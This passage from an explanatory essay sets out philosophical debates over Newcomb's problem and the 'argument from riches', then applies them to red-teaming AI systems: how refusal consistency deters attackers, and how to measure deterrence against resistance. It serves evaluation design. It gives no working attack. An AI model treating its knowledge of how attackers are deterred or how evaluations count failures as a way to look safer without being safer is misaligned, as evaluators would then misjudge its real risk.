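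Ahmed argues that anyone who thinks the voter could not have voted otherwise must reject the two-boxers' excuse in a similar version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, a chip detects brain activity that always precedes taking one box, and someone then deposits the million. Agents can take one box, and they can't do so without getting the million, so they have an opportunity to get it. Two-boxers can reply that the chip had detected nothing, so taking one box would have brought them nothing. But by the same reasoning, the voter could have voted otherwise, because the neurosurgeon was not intervening.

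Wells thinks that wealth is good evidence of rationality when opportunities are equal, as in a case called Coin Toss. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. An agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. The average monthly results are:

Taking it for free: ½ × 6,000 − ½ × 4,000 = +$1,000
Paying for it: ½ × 3,000 − ½ × 7,000 = −$2,000

The agent who pays gets as many cheques as the other agent, so only a bad decision can explain the losses. Wells concludes that we can learn about agents' decisions by comparing their wealth only if their circumstances, meaning the facts that their present choices cannot affect, don't differ systematically.

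### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells then looked for a problem with equal opportunities in which evidential agents do worse than causal ones. One candidate is a version of Newcomb's problem in which agents can look inside the opaque box first, or pay a fee to choose without looking. Evidential agents who look will take both boxes whatever they see, so they expect only $101,000. If they don't look, they will take one box and expect $900,000, so they would pay up to $799,000 not to look. With a small fee, they still end up richer than causal agents because the predictor fills more of their boxes, even though paying not to look seems absurd.

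In Newcomb Coin Toss, the predictor has no influence on the contents of the box. A fair coin again decides between the cheque and the bill, and the agent can again take the box for free or pay $3,000. After the coin toss, a predictor predicts whether the agent will pay for the box and then sets a light. The chance that she turns it on is:

| | She expects the agent to pay | She expects the agent to take it for free |
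|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | 50% | 100% |
| Bill in the box | 0% | 50% |

The agent can look at the light for free before deciding about the box, or pay a $2,000 fee to decide without looking.

Assume that the predictor is never wrong. An evidential agent who has seen the light compares these expected values:

| Light | Chance of a cheque if the agent pays | Value of paying | Chance of a cheque if the agent takes it for free | Value of taking it for free |
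|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 100% | $3,000 | 67% | $2,667 |
| Off | 33% | −$3,667 | 0% | −$4,000 |

Paying for the box looks better in both rows, so an evidential agent who looks at the light will always pay $3,000 for a box it could take for free. Before looking, the agent can see that this is a mistake, because the chance of a cheque is then 50% whether or not it pays. Paying for the box is therefore worth −$2,000, and taking it for free is worth $1,000. So the agent pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free and averages −$1,000 a month.

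A causal agent reasons that the box's contents are already settled, so paying for it would waste $3,000 whatever the light shows. It keeps the $2,000, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both agents had the same chance of a cheque, so Wells concludes that the evidential agent lost money through bad decisions.

The example requires a very accurate predictor. Wells's calculations assume she is right 99% of the time, and with these payoffs the evidential agent's behaviour changes at about 97%. If she were right 95% of the time, an evidential agent who saw the light would take the box for free and have no reason to pay the fee.

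Evidential agents could also avoid the loss if they could commit in advance to looking at the light and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that causal agents can't commit in this problem either and still do better, so the inability to commit doesn't explain the difference.

### Ahmed's reply

Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), arguing that Wells has not presented a decision problem in which the main claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example and finds that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each, though they typically have better opportunities. Ahmed also describes a case in which causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential agents but do worse.

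*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson, 2024) explains that Ahmed's objection concerns the first step, where the agents know different things about their own future choices. Evidential agents know that looking at the light will lead them to pay for the box, so looking is worth −$2,000 to them, compared with +$1,000 to causal agents. Given what they will do later, evidential agents are right to pay the fee.

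Weatherson doubts that this is a fair criticism, because the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs. One-boxers think the opaque box is probably full, and two-boxers think it is probably empty. If such differences make a comparison unfair, one-boxers cannot use their argument from riches.

Ahmed's objection works against comparing only the agents' first choices, because looking at the light leads to different results for each agent. It is weaker against comparing whole theories. Looking is worth less to evidential agents only because of what they will do next under their own theory, so the difference is a consequence of that theory.

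Weatherson gives another example, in which the agents have the same beliefs at the point where they choose differently. A player sees a fair coin land and announces "up" or "down". A second player has already predicted what the first would announce for heads and for tails, and uses that prediction and the announcement to guess how the coin landed. Everyone says "up" for heads. For tails, an evidential player says "down", which reveals the coin but scores 44 points, the most possible for tails. "Up" then reveals heads, so the player scores only 40 for heads and averages 42. A player who always says "up" reveals nothing and averages 127, mainly because heads scores 400 when the second player guesses wrong. At least one version of causal decision theory recommends always saying "up".

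The 400 points matter only when the coin lands heads, and players following either theory choose "up" for heads as long as that payoff is above zero. Yet if it were below 60, the evidential player would have the higher average. So which theory looks better can depend on a payoff that has no bearing on the choice they disagree about. Weatherson is criticizing the argument from riches, not evidential decision theory, and concludes that evidential decision theorists can't consistently use that argument.

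### Comparing players on the same rounds

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica compares what each of them would average over many rounds if the predictor responded to each player separately. Chloe objects that Erica would then have more money in front of her, and wants to compare both players on the same rounds. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the averages are:

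| | On the one-boxer's rounds | On the two-boxer's rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

This is the S(A, B) table with money in place of failure rates. As with the two lending models, one policy is better in both columns but worse when each policy faces the situations it induces.

Erica then shows that Chloe's method can fail. Suppose the predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors, black or white, she expects the player not to open, and she is right 80% of the time. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door on the same rounds. The reverse is true for someone who always opens the white door, so Chloe's test rules out both choices.

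The method fails because the predictor set up those rounds for a different player. Opening the white door in the black-door player's rounds makes a player unpredictable, and only an unpredictable player can get the $80. Replaying A's attacks on B has the same limitation, because the attacker was looking for A's weaknesses.

Chloe's final proposal is to let each player have their own rounds but count only how much their choice gained or lost compared with the alternative on those rounds. Taking both boxes then gains $1,000, and taking one box loses $1,000. Opening either door loses $60, so both doors are acceptable.

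This proposal has an awkward result in another game. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take X. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a player who takes X averages $10, and a player who takes Y gets $20. But given what is already in the envelopes, the first player loses an average of only $10 by not taking Y, while the second loses an average of $70 by not taking X. Chloe's rule therefore requires her to take X and end up poorer on average. Chloe accepts this because she wants to measure how well people use the opportunities they get, but Erica calls it silly, and they never agree. Chloe's measure, like external regret, measures how well a player handled a given set of rounds, but a player who does better on it can still end up with less money.

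### Where the experiment starts

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes judging decision theories by their results in experiments that, like drug trials, vary one thing and hold the rest constant. Greene traces the dispute over Newcomb's problem to a disagreement about what to vary. If only the act varies, the contents of the box are already fixed, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. An experiment that varies the decision theory starts when the agent adopts it, before the prediction, so a theory that recommends taking one box tends to bring $1 million.

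Greene says someone might vary the theory because it would be odd if being rational held people back when they had the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck as others. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene requires accurate beliefs and rules out rewards or penalties for the theory itself. Similarly, a flu drug is no less effective because someone poisons the patients who take it. Greene also assumes unlimited computing power.

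Greene finds that evidential decision theory's success under this approach doesn't generalise, so the approach doesn't vindicate the theory. If both boxes are transparent, evidential agents take both whatever they see. The predictor foresees this, so they tend to end up as poor as causal agents, while agents who would take one box even then tend to get the million. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem. If so, an experimenter also has to decide which problems to include and how much weight to give each. With the figures above, evidential agents average $799,000 more than causal agents in each Newcomb's problem but only $2,000 less in each Newcomb Coin Toss. Causal agents would therefore earn more overall only in a set with at least 400 Newcomb Coin Tosses for every Newcomb's problem.

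### A system that deters attackers

These philosophers discuss rational choice, so any conclusion about testing AI systems is an inference from their arguments. If a fair comparison requires equal opportunities, a system's policy must not determine which situations it gets. The evaluator would have to give the systems the same situations or assign situations at random, which rules out separate adaptive red-team exercises for each system. But if provoking fewer attacks is itself a merit, the evaluator should compare the systems on the situations that each one brings about.

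Suppose system A refuses harmful requests in the same way every time, so casual attackers soon give up. System B's refusals vary, which encourages people to keep rewording their requests. The systems are equally resistant to any given attack: 1% of casual attacks and 10% of determined attacks succeed against either of them. The average monthly figures are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
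| Casual attacks | 100 | 900 |
| Determined attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Successful attacks | 11 | 19 |
| Success rate per attack | 5.5% | 1.9% |

Both systems would fail 11 times on A's attacks and 19 times on B's, so they tie on shared attacks and on Chloe's final measure. When each system faces its own attacks, A fails eight fewer times a month than B. A looks worse on success rate per attack only because the attacks it deterred were mostly easy to resist. An evaluator who wants to give credit for deterrence should therefore count failures per month or per user.

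Whether A has taken away the casual attackers' opportunity depends on what "opportunity" means. Ahmed imagines a neighbour who owns a gun in a state known to detect and severely punish every crime. In one sense the state has removed the neighbour's opportunity to shoot, because it keeps the neighbour from choosing to. In another sense the neighbour still has the opportunity, because nothing would prevent the shooting if the neighbour chose to shoot. Similarly, A keeps most casual attackers from trying, but anyone who tried anyway would succeed as often as against B. A company forecasting incidents needs to know how many people will try, while an engineer studying A's resistance needs to know how often attempts succeed.

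The two sides may disagree less about deterrence than about Newcomb's problem. Chloe says that she would reconsider taking both boxes if taking one box in the first round caused a better prediction in the second. Likewise, a causal decision theorist can give A credit when attackers give up because A has refused them, since A's earlier answers caused the drop in attacks. The two sides still disagree about people who foresee A's refusals and never try, as the blackmailer did with the functional agent. The company's decision to release A caused these people to stay away, though none of A's refusals did, so under both theories a company choosing between A and B should count all the attacks that A deters.

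Deterrence is evidence about A's behaviour only if that behaviour produced it. If people leave A alone because its maker is known for suing attackers, A is in the position of the blue-eyed agent. Deterrence can also disappear if someone publishes an attack that works on A. The casual attackers may then come back, and A would fail at least as often as B. The score on shared attacks is a better indicator of that risk.

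A red team with a fixed number of attempts can't measure deterrence, because its members have to keep going after a refusal. An evaluator could instead assign attackers to A or B at random, pay them for each success, let them stop at any time and count the successes per attacker. If the two groups differed in how long they persisted by more than chance would produce, the difference would be an effect of the system. The evaluator could then try a random sample of each group's attacks on the other system, to see how much of the difference in successes comes from deterrence and how much from resistance. The experiment would still miss people who would never have tried to attack A.
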